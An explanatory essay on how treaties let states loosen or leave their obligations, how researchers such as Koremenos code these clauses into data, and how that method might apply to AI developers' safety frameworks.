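# Coding escape, flexibility and withdrawal clauses in treaties, and applying the codes to AI developers' safety frameworks

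## Which clauses let a state loosen or leave a treaty?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Once it is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Most treaties contain flexibility provisions, which are clauses that let a party adjust, suspend or end its obligations without breaching the agreement. These provisions usually appear among the final clauses, near the end of the text. *(Re)discovering the continent*, by Barbara Koremenos (2016), puts the number of international agreements and updates in force at close to 200,000. In her random sample, the average agreement has a clause for leaving but none for temporary escape.

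Researchers have turned such clauses into data by asking the same fixed questions about many treaties. The method might also work for developer frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. A developer writes its framework alone and can usually amend it or waive a requirement by its own decision. Anyone judging how firm a framework's commitments are will ask many of the questions a treaty lawyer asks, starting with who may loosen them and on what conditions.

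### The clauses

A state can loosen a treaty at the moment it joins. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general law on treaties, defines a reservation as a statement a state makes on joining that aims "to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" for that state. The United States did something close to this when it joined the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948. The WHO's constitution has no general withdrawal clause, so Congress attached a condition that the United States could leave on one year's notice, provided it had paid its dues for the current fiscal year. President Truman submitted the acceptance "subject to" that condition, and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body of member states, approved it unanimously, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The condition added a right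 instead of removing a duty, but like a reservation, it put one member on different terms from the rest.

An escape clause applies later, once the treaty binds. It lets a party suspend some obligations temporarily, under stated conditions, without leaving the treaty. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, gives the example of Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty. From 1947 to 1994, it let a member raise trade barriers temporarily when "unforeseen developments" led to imports that were seriously injuring domestic producers. If the member offered no compensation, the countries that lost trade could suspend "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own.

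Human rights treaties have their own version, called derogation, which lets a state suspend certain rights during an emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is one such clause. The drafters expected governments to come under pressure to restrict liberties in a crisis, and expected some to use a crisis as a pretext. Helfer explains that they therefore subjected derogation to limits, duties to notify and international review, and some rights cannot be suspended at all.

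Amendment changes the text of the treaty itself. Article 13 of the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, the United Nations treaty on anti-personnel mines, sets out a typical procedure. Any party may propose an amendment. If a majority of parties support further consideration within 30 days of the proposal's circulation, a conference meets, where two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment. It takes effect once a majority of all parties have formally accepted it, and only for parties that have accepted it.

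The same treaty rules out two other devices, reservations (Article 19) and limited duration (Article 20). Many agreements do have limited duration. New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was to last ten years, and the parties could extend it by no more than five. When such a term runs out, the agreement ends without anyone having to renounce it, and any party that wants it to continue must negotiate for that.

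Suspension puts the operation of a treaty on hold without ending it, for one party or for all of them. An escape clause gives written permission to do this for some obligations, whereas suspension as a legal category can cover the whole treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it had decided "to suspend the operation" of the Mine Ban Convention (United Nations, *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)*, 2025). Russia, which never joined the Convention, had been using anti-personnel mines in its war against Ukraine. The Convention has no suspension clause, and in December 2025 the states parties concluded that it does not permit suspension. Norwegian People's Aid welcomed that decision as critically important in *States Parties Affirm*.

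Withdrawal, also called denunciation or exit, is a party's own act ending all its obligations under a treaty. A state that wants to leave the Mine Ban Convention must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General (the treaty's depositary, or official record-keeper) and the Security Council, and must explain its reasons in full. Its withdrawal takes effect six months later, at the end of the notice period. Some treaties also set a waiting period, during which a new party may not announce withdrawal. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the Mine Ban Convention, and Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine could not do the same, because a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months expire remains bound until the conflict ends.

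Article 20 requires reasons but gives nobody the power to reject them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was more explicit, allowing either side to leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging, because the party that invokes it also decides whether its conditions are met.

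### Helfer's typology

Helfer sorts these and many other devices by when in a treaty's life they operate and by whether one state can use them alone. He also separates formal mechanisms from informal practices, which need no clause. The table gives his main entries.

| Stage | Who acts | Formal mechanisms | Informal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | One state | Reservations; declarations; limits on territorial application | Statements of future intent |
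| Entry into force | States together | Provisional application; phased obligations; a minimum number of ratifications | Working arrangements; practices that rest on unratified treaties |
| Treaty in force | One state | Escape clauses; self-judging exclusions | Own reading of ambiguous terms; withholding funds; noncompliance |
| Treaty in force | States together | Exceptions; special treatment for developing countries; amendment; delegation to courts or organizations | Interpretation through conduct; unwritten side agreements |
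| End of obligations | One state | Denunciation and withdrawal | Staying away from treaty activities |
| End of obligations | States together | Limited duration; formal suspension; termination | De facto suspension, for instance in wartime; disuse |

A device that a state can use alone typically reduces uncertainty for that state only, while a collective one generally lowers the risk for every party. The devices can also substitute for one another. Helfer draws on Richard Bilder, an earlier writer on risk in international agreements, who observed that a treaty with a short term or an easy exit has less need for more specific safeguards. A missing escape clause is therefore weak evidence that a treaty is rigid, because the drafters may have provided flexibility elsewhere.

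The informal column is harder to work with. Some commentators treat noncompliance itself as a kind of flexibility, a safety valve for the system. That stretches the word considerably, since flexibility provisions are meant to be used without breaking the agreement. But informal behavior does matter, because two treaties with identical clauses can differ a great deal in practice if the parties to one of them routinely withhold funds or reinterpret vague terms. Helfer observes that scholars have learned far more about how states design clauses than about how the parties then behave.

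Ukraine's announcement doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In the typology, formal suspension is a collective act, and a single state can get temporary relief only through an escape clause. The Mine Ban Convention has no escape clause, so a lawyer has to look outside the treaty for a case like this.

### The default rules

Where a treaty has no clause on a point, the Vienna Convention, in force since 1980, usually supplies a rule. Most of its rules on these matters apply only if the parties have not agreed otherwise.

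A state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it or allows only certain others, or unless the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's "object and purpose". Another state that raises no objection within twelve months has normally accepted the reservation. If it does object, the treaty still applies between the two states unless the objector definitely states otherwise, but the disputed provisions do not apply between them to the extent of the reservation. An accepted reservation works in both directions, so a state that excuses itself from a duty cannot hold the accepting state to the same duty. If the treaty founds an international organization, the organization's competent body must accept the reservation. The World Health Assembly had done much the same for the United States two decades before the Convention existed.

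Under these articles, amending a treaty requires agreement, so one party cannot change the terms by itself. Every party to a multilateral treaty has the right to take part in negotiating an amendment, and a party that does not accept the result remains bound by the old text. A smaller group of parties may modify the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it and the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or undercut the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

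A state may suspend a treaty under the treaty's own terms, with the consent of all parties, or on a short list of special grounds. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, tests Ukraine's case against these grounds in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He first considers the argument that a state entitled to withdraw may also take the lesser step of suspending. Suspension would then have to meet the conditions for withdrawal, which postpone its effect until the war is over. Most of the general grounds fail because the other parties did not consent, Russia cannot have breached a treaty it never joined, and compliance remains physically possible.

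The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed, and the parties must not have foreseen it. Kolb reports that no international tribunal has found such a change since the Vienna Convention entered into force. He does not entirely rule out Ukraine's argument, but he doubts it, partly because the Mine Ban Convention forbids the use of mines "under any circumstances". He adds that even a valid claim would have to go through a procedure involving the other parties before it had any effect.

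Article 56 is the central rule on withdrawal. A state may not leave a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* uses the records of the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the draft, to show that this wording is a compromise. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed a presumption that such treaties end only by mutual agreement, with exceptions for alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock, who took up the question after him, disagreed. He drew up one list of treaties that states could leave, including trade treaties, alliances and the constitutions of international organizations, and another of treaties they could not, which covered boundary settlements, peace treaties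 and disarmament treaties. The drafters could not agree on the lists and settled for the words "intended" and "nature", whose meaning is still disputed.

North Korea tested the rule in 1997 by trying to denounce the ICCPR. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors that treaty, answered that the lack of an exit clause was deliberate, because other human rights treaties of the same period had one. It added that the rights belong to the people living in a country and that a change of government cannot take them away. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the denunciation, on the ground that Article 54 required the consent of every other party. North Korea seems to have given way, since it sent the Committee an overdue report in 2000.

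Argentina's withdrawal from the WHO has been less orderly. Its notice of March 2025 relied on Articles 54 and 56. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* reports that the WHO's Director-General advised against accepting the notice. Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* quotes a WHO report that states that the drafters of the constitution "deliberately omitted any withdrawal clause". That is strong evidence of what the parties intended. But Argentina could still argue from the nature of the treaty, because Waldock had counted the constitutions of international organizations among the treaties a state may leave. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly "noted" the notification in a compromise text, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina's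 Withdrawal* reports that the text refrains from formally recognising the departure. The member states thus avoided setting a precedent and did little to clarify Article 56.

### Easy exit and hard exit

Drafters could avoid these disputes by writing a generous exit clause into every treaty. Helfer compares such a clause to an insurance policy, because a government that knows it can leave if the bargain turns out badly is readier to join and may accept deeper commitments. Once the treaty is in force, however, the same clause lets a party leave, or credibly threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Partners who expect this invest less in their own compliance.

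If a treaty is hard to leave, some states will refuse to join. Others will join and then break the rules when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome, because they have no other way out. Negotiators have to decide how hard to make exit without knowing which shocks will come, and much of the theory of escape clauses concerns how to make that choice.

Article 20 of the Mine Ban Convention lets a state withdraw easily in peacetime but not during a war. Five states that feared a war with Russia left before one could prevent them from leaving. Ukraine, already at war, announced a suspension that the other parties regard as impermissible, so any use of these mines would be a breach unless its argument from changed circumstances succeeds. Given that Russia is their neighbour, it would be unfair to call the five departures opportunism in the ordinary sense, and one treaty in one war is weak evidence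 about treaties in general. Kolb, writing for the Lieber Institute, raises the possibility that governments that have watched Ukraine's difficulty will hesitate to join the next humanitarian treaty with a similar clause.

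## How do researchers turn these clauses into data?

To code a treaty, researchers read its text against fixed questions and record each answer as a value they can count and compare. For the Mine Ban Convention, a coder would enter "yes" for a withdrawal clause, six for the months of notice and "no" for an escape clause. The answers become useful when researchers have them for a few hundred treaties and can check, for example, whether arms treaties have longer notice periods than investment treaties.

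Much of what political scientists know about these clauses comes from the Continent of International Law project (COIL), which Barbara Koremenos runs at the University of Michigan. When she began, scholars had good data on wars but mostly case studies on cooperation. The few quantitative studies of cooperation counted intergovernmental organizations, which most treaties don't create. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) calls these organizations "entities with hallways and bathrooms". *The COIL sample* (2016), a chapter of her later book, adds that a few famous treaties had shaped beliefs about all the others. For instance, scholars who studied the World Trade Organization came to expect an incentive to cheat in every economic agreement.

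### Drawing the sample

The United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN body. The registered treaties are collected in the United Nations Treaty Series, which held more than 50,000 agreements when Koremenos described her method in 2009. The UN indexes them under about 300 subject terms. She grouped eight of these terms into four issue areas: economics (monetary matters, investment, finance and agricultural commodities), the environment, human rights, and security, which includes disarmament. For each area, she printed the full list of agreements, shuffled it using a random number generator, and checked each agreement in turn against five exclusion rules.

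She left out agreements that only arrange the negotiation of other agreements. She also required at least two states as parties, which ruled out treaties between a single state and an international organization, the largest group she excluded. She excluded texts so vague that no one could judge whether a party had met its obligations, and texts that merely carry out the terms of an earlier agreement. Both rules come from the US federal regulations that define which agreements the government must report to Congress. She counted a renegotiated agreement as new, but not an extension of an existing one.

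*What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos, 2012) reports a final sample of 234 agreements: 103 on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security. Drawing treaties at random helps guard against studying only famous ones, but the sample can represent only the list it came from. Trade is not among the eight subject terms, so the sample is a poor guide to safeguard clauses like Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the classic escape clause. It also contains no informal agreements and no failed negotiations. Because Koremenos drew separately from each area, any percentage for the whole sample depends on how many treaties she took from each, and economic agreements make up 44% of the total.

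### From text to values

Coders answer more than 500 questions about each agreement, in ten sections that cover membership, monitoring, dispute resolution, budgets and many other topics. The last section deals with flexibility: reviews, duration, extension, renegotiation, amendment, escape, withdrawal, termination, and reservations and declarations.

Coders record whether a treaty has an escape or withdrawal clause and, if it does, how strict the clause is. For an escape clause, they record whether a state needs approval to use it and whether the state must prove that its circumstances are exceptional. For a withdrawal clause, they record the notice period and the waiting period. They code presence and strictness separately so that nobody has to decide in advance whether a strict withdrawal clause makes a treaty more or less flexible.

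The coders work from the treaty's text and do not guess what the negotiators "really meant". Koremenos argues that such guesses would be endlessly controversial, and impossible for most treaties in a random sample, because nobody has written the histories of obscure ones such as minor loan agreements. She therefore wrote a glossary of definitions that can be applied to the text alone. It includes terms such as "compliance" and "delegation", which are central to her field but which, she says, scholars had never defined with clear boundaries. *Data Files*, on the project's website, provides the glossary, the full coding instrument and the data so that others can repeat or dispute the work.

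Coders train for nine months, which includes two semester-long courses with Koremenos. At least two coders then code each agreement independently. On average they disagree on about 15 questions, or 4% of those with quantitative answers, and the rate for individual agreements ranges from 2% to 15%. Koremenos discusses the disagreements with the coders and settles them.

A 4% disagreement rate is good, but somewhat less impressive than it looks because many of the questions are easy. Two people will rarely differ over whether a three-page treaty on forest fires creates a budget committee, and every such question lowers the average. The disagreements that matter are probably concentrated in a few questions of judgment, which an average can't show. Koremenos took extra care with one of these, the precision of a treaty's language, which coders rate on a four-step scale. A tax treaty between Italy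 and Australia counts as very precise because whole articles define its terms. The Genocide Convention counts as very vague, partly because it doesn't say whether states must intervene by force. Coders normally finish one agreement before starting the next, so their sense of "somewhat vague" could drift over the months. A third coder therefore went through the entire sample rating only precision.

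### How common are the clauses?

Koremenos (2016) reports in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* that 19% of agreements in the COIL sample (roughly 44) have an escape clause and 70% (roughly 164) have a withdrawal provision. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no escape clause, withdrawal provision or limited duration. When flexibility of any kind is counted, 96% of agreements have some, as she reports in *(Re)discovering the continent*. Limited duration is the norm, with end dates in over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

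Reservations vary much more by subject. When the agreements entered into force, states had attached reservations to 1% of the economic ones and 32% of the human rights ones, or about one economic agreement and 13 human rights agreements in the sample. The contrast is real, but with counts this small, a few agreements could shift the exact percentages.

The reservation figures also differ from the rest because they count reservations that states made, while the escape and withdrawal figures count clauses in a text, whether or not any state ever uses them. A treaty that permits reservations but attracts none adds nothing to the total, and a reservation by a state that joins ten years later comes too late to be counted. These numbers therefore don't show that drafters write withdrawal clauses far more often than they permit reservations.

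Neither kind of count is better in general. Koremenos holds that some provisions matter even if states rarely or never invoke them, because their existence affects what the parties expect of each other. If that is right, counting uses would miss much of their effect. But a count of clauses doesn't show whether states rely on a procedure or have forgotten it. Researchers need both counts to judge how firm a commitment is, and COIL mostly provides data on treaty text.

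An earlier, lower figure for withdrawal is still cited. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties, compared with 70% in the later, larger sample. Helfer cautions that most of the 142 treaties were bilateral, and that exit clauses seem, on anecdotal evidence, to be more common in multilateral ones. This is a good reason not to apply the 60% figure to large multilateral treaties, but it explains the rise to 70% only if the larger sample has a higher share of multilateral treaties.

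The treaties' dates are a likelier explanation for the rise in withdrawal clauses. Koremenos drew the first sample when the online Treaty Series went no further than December 1986. The UN later extended the series to February 2005, and she enlarged the sample to match, with little change in the balance between issue areas. Withdrawal clauses appear in 60% of the original 142 treaties (about 85) and 70% of the enlarged sample of 234 (about 164). If the original treaties stayed in the sample and kept their codes, about 79 of the 92 added treaties, or roughly 85%, have a withdrawal clause. That would be too large a change in drafting habits to attribute to sampling chance. The sample alone cannot show whether later negotiators had become more cautious or were simply copying one another's final clauses.

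### Schemes for a single field

A scheme that covers one field can include questions that would make no sense in others. DESTA (Design of Trade Agreements), a dataset that Andreas Dür, Leonardo Baccini and Manfred Elsig introduced in 2014, covers trade, which COIL leaves out. Its coders record more than 100 items for each preferential trade agreement, under ten headings such as services, investment and trade remedies. Under trade remedies, they can note whether a country may raise barriers against a sudden surge of imports or impose duties on goods that foreign firms sell below their normal price. COIL's questions about escape clauses have to be general enough to fit both a coffee agreement and a disarmament treaty. Because DESTA's questions are specific to trade, researchers cannot use it to compare trade with human rights.

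Researchers have several schemes for coding environmental treaties. The IEA Database Project, which collects international environmental agreements at the University of Oregon, includes a 2007 coding of 172 of them by Ronald Mitchell and Steven Rothman. One of its questions is whether an agreement has provisions on terminating, withdrawing from, suspending or invalidating its terms, and the answer is yes for 146, or 85%. This figure isn't comparable to COIL's 70%, because a treaty can qualify without containing any right to withdraw. Such a broad question is quick to answer and hard to get wrong, but the answer doesn't show whether one state may leave on its own or all the parties must agree to end the treaty.

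Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features* describes a more ambitious measure, the flexibility index of Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock (2021). It adds up six features:

- exceptions to the main obligations
- an explicit possibility of making reservations
- a notice period of less than 12 months for withdrawal
- a minimum validity period of less than five years
- a right to withdraw from part of the agreement
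- a fixed duration with the possibility of renewal

The index covers 2,090 agreements, far more than COIL, and gives each agreement one point for each of six features it has. Scores range from 0 to 3, with a mean of 0.878, so no agreement has more than three of the features.

A researcher can plot a single score over time, or test whether treaties with more members score higher. But using a single score means accepting that a point for reservations counts as much as a point for short notice.

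### Coding the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change shows what information each of the two approaches keeps and loses. Article 27 forbids reservations. Article 28 lets a party give notice of withdrawal once the Agreement has been in force for that party for three years. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice is received, or on a later date if the notice specifies one. The Agreement is too recent to be in COIL's sample, but anyone can answer COIL's questions about it.

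| Provision | Value under COIL's questions | Points in the additive index |
|---|---|---|
| Escape or exceptions | No escape clause | 0 |
| Reservations | Prohibited | 0 |
| Notice period | 12 months | 0 |
| Waiting period | 3 years | 1 |
| Withdrawal from part of the agreement | None | 0 |
| Duration | No end date | 0 |
| Total | Not calculated | 1 |

The Agreement's single point depends on reading "minimum validity period" as the time during which a party may not give notice. Another coder might also score the top row differently, because the Agreement gives developing countries some latitude in how they report their emissions. If that counts as an exception to the main obligations, the total rises from one to two. No treaty scores above three on this scale, so one such decision can move an agreement from average to highly flexible.

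A total of one would mislead even if every coder agreed on it. The Paris Agreement gets that point because its three-year waiting period is shorter than five years and so counts as flexible. Yet the waiting period is a restriction, and it kept the United States in the Agreement after its government had decided to leave. President Trump announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017. As Huikuri (2023) explains, the Agreement allowed no withdrawal in its first three years and then required 12 months' notice. The United States could not give notice until November 2019 and left a year later. The answers to COIL's questions record both periods, so a reader can work out the delay from them but not from the total.

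The thresholds discard information as well. A notice period of eleven months scores a point but one of twelve months doesn't, and a one-month waiting period counts the same as a four-year one. A treaty that permits reservations but has no exit clause could get the same total of one as the Paris Agreement, even though a government that regretted joining would have very different options under the two. The list of six features also omits some devices, including one of the strictest exit terms in any treaty. Huikuri notes that the Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

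Both schemes miss the largest source of flexibility in the Paris Agreement, which is that each party sets its own emissions target. A state that sets its own obligation has little need for a reservation against it, so the zero for reservations, read alone, makes the Agreement look stricter than it is. A coder who reads only the final clauses will not find this flexibility, because it is in the substantive articles.

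How researchers combine features can also change a study's findings. Koremenos wanted to measure how complete a treaty is, or how fully it provides for future events. She expected less complete treaties to rely more on arbitrators or courts to fill the gaps. She first added up a treaty's ratings for simplicity and precision, its length, and whether it had annexes and referred to other treaties. The sum had almost no correlation with the use of arbitrators or courts (−0.027). She then combined the same measures by factor analysis, which weights each one by how closely it moves with the others. The correlation became −0.451, which was much stronger and in the expected direction.

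She took the stronger result as a sign that factor analysis had measured completeness better. That is reasonable if the theory is true, but she was still testing the theory. A more cautious conclusion is that how researchers combine codes can determine whether a relationship appears at all, so they should choose the method before they see the results.

In *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos argues that flexibility devices are not substitutes for one another, because each addresses a different set of problems. If so, any total, however well weighted, mixes unlike things. Bilder, whom Helfer follows, thought that a short term or an easy exit reduces the need for other safeguards. On that view, a treaty with one generous exit clause may be as flexible as a treaty with three weak devices, but an index that simply adds up the devices would rank it lower.

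### What does a blank mean?

When a treaty lacks a clause, the obvious entry is zero, but what that zero means depends on the law that applies when the treaty is silent. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may normally attach reservations to a treaty that does not mention them, but normally may not withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal. A treaty that is silent on both therefore gives states flexibility when they join but little when they want to leave.

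The additive index gives a point only if a treaty explicitly allows reservations. The Paris Agreement, which forbids them, scores zero, and so does a treaty that never mentions them, even though that treaty allows them within limits. Université Laval also lists a 2020 scheme by Mitchell and colleagues that has a separate value for missing language. Of its 517 environmental agreements, 368 do not mention reservations, 81 prohibit them, and 68 allow at least some. An index that combines the first two groups treats 87% of the agreements as equally strict on reservations.

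The same scheme separates 362 agreements that do not mention duration from 72 that expressly continue indefinitely. The distinction has less legal effect here, since a treaty without an end date normally continues anyway, but it may still matter to a researcher who wants to know what the negotiators discussed. Recording silence separately takes little extra work, and anyone who does not need the distinction can merge the values later. A coder who has entered zeros throughout would have to reread every treaty to recover it. For AI developers' frameworks, the separate value would be essential, because no equivalent of the Vienna Convention supplies a default rule when a framework does not mention waivers.

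A researcher may also want to know why the drafters left a clause out. Koremenos gives three possible reasons. The situation may not require the clause. Another provision may serve the same purpose, as when very precise wording reduces the need for a court to interpret the treaty. Or the states may need the clause but deliberately leave it unwritten and rely on a shared understanding of what will happen. Her example of the third is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no formal punishment provisions even though the temptation to cheat is strong and the consequences could be devastating.

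All three look the same in the text. To separate them, she modeled when a treaty should contain a punishment clause, then looked for treaties that should have one but don't. The model is a probit regression, which estimates the probability of such a clause from a treaty's characteristics. Its main inputs are whether the parties face an enforcement problem (each gains by defecting while the others comply), a commitment problem (a government cannot be trusted to keep its current policy later) or difficulty observing one another's behavior. It also includes the issue area and whether the treaty is bilateral.

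For a multilateral human rights treaty with a commitment problem and hard-to-observe behavior, the calculation starts from a constant of −1.076 and adds 0.162 for human rights, 1.381 for the commitment problem and 0.419 for the difficulty of observation. The total is 0.886, which corresponds to a probability of 81% on the normal curve. The model gives this figure for the ICCPR, the covenant that North Korea tried to leave, although the covenant has no punishment clause.

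With a cutoff of 50%, the model classifies 84.6% of the 234 treaties correctly. That is better than guessing "no" every time, which would be right about 67% of the time because only a third of the treaties have punishment clauses. The model also predicts a punishment clause in 14 treaties that lack one, seven of which are human rights agreements.

Koremenos treats the 14 only as candidates for unwritten punishment. An unexplained gap could equally come from a coding error or a cause the model omits. For the human rights treaties, she points to another scholar's explanation that citizens and courts at home enforce them, which would make an unwritten threat from other states unnecessary.

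Koremenos also tested whether states leave punishment unwritten when they are too different from one another to agree on terms. Two measures of democracy support this idea, but a third does not, and neither does a measure based on how the parties vote at the United Nations. The voting result depends on one line of a glossary, under which a right to complain to the UN Security Council counts as a punishment provision. If she does not count it, the difference in voting becomes large and statistically significant.

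### Inferring the problem behind a treaty

The test for missing clauses works only if the coders have correctly identified the problem each treaty addresses. Most of the theory in the field also depends on this, because it explains clauses by cooperation problems, the obstacles an agreement is supposed to overcome. These problems are much harder to code than the clauses, because a treaty's notice period is written in its text, while a party's incentive to cheat seldom is.

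COIL's coders record each problem as high or low, where "low" means only that the problem falls below a threshold of severity. *Coding rules* (2016), an appendix to the COIL book, gives a test for a high enforcement problem: at least some states must do better by defecting while another cooperates than they would if both cooperated. Arms control usually meets this test, since a state that limits a weapon while its rival secretly builds it is at a disadvantage. Women's right to vote doesn't meet it, because if one country takes the vote away from women, its treaty partners have no reason to do the same. The rule also covers firms and other groups within a state, which may have reasons to cheat even when their government has none.

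An agreement can have several problems at once. The coders found four in a 1974 treaty between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Sound, the strait that separates them. Neither country could easily see what the other was discharging, nobody knew how much pollution the water could absorb, weaker rules would have saved towns and industries money, and each country's waste damaged the other's fishing. In the first sample, uncertainty about future conditions and consequences was the most common problem, present in 66% of agreements, compared with 27% for enforcement problems and 18% for commitment problems.

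Coding can become circular. Suppose a coder sees a harsh punishment clause, concludes that the parties must have feared cheating, and records an enforcement problem. A later analysis will then show a correlation between enforcement problems and punishment clauses that the coding itself produced.

Koremenos concedes that coders must infer the problem a treaty addresses from the treaty itself. "I see no way around this," she writes of a random sample covering so many subjects. She argues that her procedure nevertheless avoids circular reasoning. Different groups code the problems and the clauses, and those coding the problems look only at a treaty's substantive goals and ignore its procedural clauses. They also read about relations between the parties in the decade or two before signature and the state of the field at the time, and use the negotiators' own accounts where these exist.

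This answers the simplest form of the objection, because a coder who has not used the punishment clause as evidence cannot have inferred the problem from it. But the separation is incomplete. Koremenos, whose theory is under test, helped code the problems and also settled disagreements about the clauses. The students who coded the problems with her were trained in the same rationalist approach, so they knew what kinds of problem the theory expects states to have.

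Substance and procedure are also hard to separate in some treaties. The coders classified a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius as involving a commitment problem, reasoning that Mauritius wanted to bind future regimes so that foreigners would invest. That is plausible given the island's troubled history, but the published justification quotes no Mauritian official. Protecting foreign investors is also both the treaty's goal and the means by which it binds the government, so a coder who identifies the goal already knows much about the design.

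Koremenos has published selected justifications and offers the rest on request, so critics can challenge individual codes instead of rejecting the whole method. A harder test would be to give the historical record, but not the treaty's text, to coders who don't know the theory and see whether they identify the same problems.

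## Why put an escape clause in a rule that states want kept?

An escape clause lets a state suspend a promise when keeping it has become difficult, which is also when its partners most want to rely on that promise. Trade negotiators still put such a clause, called a safeguard, in almost every agreement. They often spend more time on safeguards and exceptions than on how far to open their markets. The standard explanation, like the insurance argument for exit clauses, is that governments cannot foresee which promises will become politically unbearable at home.

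### Three conjectures

The Rational Design project, a special issue of the journal *International Organization* published in autumn 2001, turned this explanation into a general theory. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by the project's organizers, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, starts from the premise that states design institutions deliberately to advance their own goals. If so, treaties differ because the problems behind them differ. The framework contains 16 conjectures, three of them about flexibility. The organizers call them conjectures because they adapted the reasoning from existing game-theory models without formally deriving each one.

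One conjecture is that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world, that is, about an agreement's consequences. After a price shock, a rigid agreement may work against a state that signed it, but a state that refuses to sign loses the gains from cooperation. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states are risk-averse, so they prefer a sure result to a gamble with the same average outcome. Such states stay out when the uncertainty is great and the likely gains are small. If the odds are somewhat better, the chance to adjust after a shock can be enough to persuade them to join.

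Treaties should also be more flexible when the distribution problem is more severe. This problem arises when several bargains are possible and each favors a different party. James Fearon, a political scientist, had noticed that the longer an agreement will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms. If the parties can revise or suspend the terms later, a poor share today does them less harm, so they have less reason to hold out.

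By contrast, the conjecture about numbers is that flexibility decreases as the number of parties grows. (The summary in Helfer wrongly gives this as an increase.) Renegotiation among many states is slow, and any of them can obstruct it to get a larger share. Each also has an incentive to read an escape clause more broadly than the drafters intended. Koremenos and colleagues observe that commodity agreements among 40 or so countries are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7. They add that a large group may switch to an escape clause policed by a central body, because that is easier than reopening the whole text. A large treaty with an escape clause therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, which makes it rather hard to test on escape clauses alone.

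Escape clauses are a form of what the project calls adaptive flexibility. They isolate a special problem, such as a surge of steel imports from a few countries, and leave the rest of the agreement unchanged. End dates and planned renegotiation go further, because they reopen the terms themselves to negotiation.

### A price for escaping

The project takes its formal account of escape clauses from Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Their model has two countries that trade over many periods. Each government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of its own firms. The weight it gives to profits changes unpredictably from one period to the next, perhaps because a foreign competitor has cut its prices or an industry has become important in an election. When the weight is high, the government gains more from raising tariffs. Each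 government knows how much pressure it is under now, but not how much its partner is under, and neither knows what later periods will bring.

In any single period, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by protecting its own market while the other stays open, but both are better off with both markets open than with both protected. The textbook solution to this enforcement problem is for each side to threaten to retaliate forever if the other cheats. Cheating then brings one period of extra gain and a loss in every later period.

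Whether the threat works depends on how much governments value the future. Let B be the gain from cheating in a given period, P the expected value of a period of mutual cooperation, and N the expected value of a period of mutual protection. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a government would give today for one unit of benefit next period. The threat deters cheating in every period if

δ > Bmax / (P − N + Bmax)

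where Bmax is the largest gain from cheating that could ever arise. The weak point is Bmax, because cooperation has to survive the worst shock and not just the ordinary ones. A government that gives way once, under pressure it did not choose, loses the agreement for good.

George Downs and David Rocke had already studied a milder remedy, in which states retaliate for a limited time and then forgive. In their analysis, uncertainty about domestic politics leads to shorter punishments and less cooperation. Rosendorff and Milner add an option: a government may accept a penalty, k, and protect its industry for one period. Its partner does not retaliate, because it may want to use the same option later. Both then resume cooperation.

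A government now compares three quantities: the pressure B, the price k, and the loss K that it would suffer if the agreement ended.

- If the pressure is below the price, and no greater than the loss from ending the agreement, it keeps its promise.
- If the pressure is at or above the price, and the price is no greater than K, it pays and escapes.
- If both the pressure and the price are greater than K, it breaches, and cooperation ends for good.

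A government makes the payment without a court having to collect it, because the agreement is worth more to it than the payment. It pays in public so that others can tell an escape from a breach. The international institution only has to check that the payment was made and tell the other members. In the model, the payment is a pure loss to the state that makes it, and the partner whose exports suffer receives nothing. Trade law has usually let the partner demand lower barriers on other goods as compensation.

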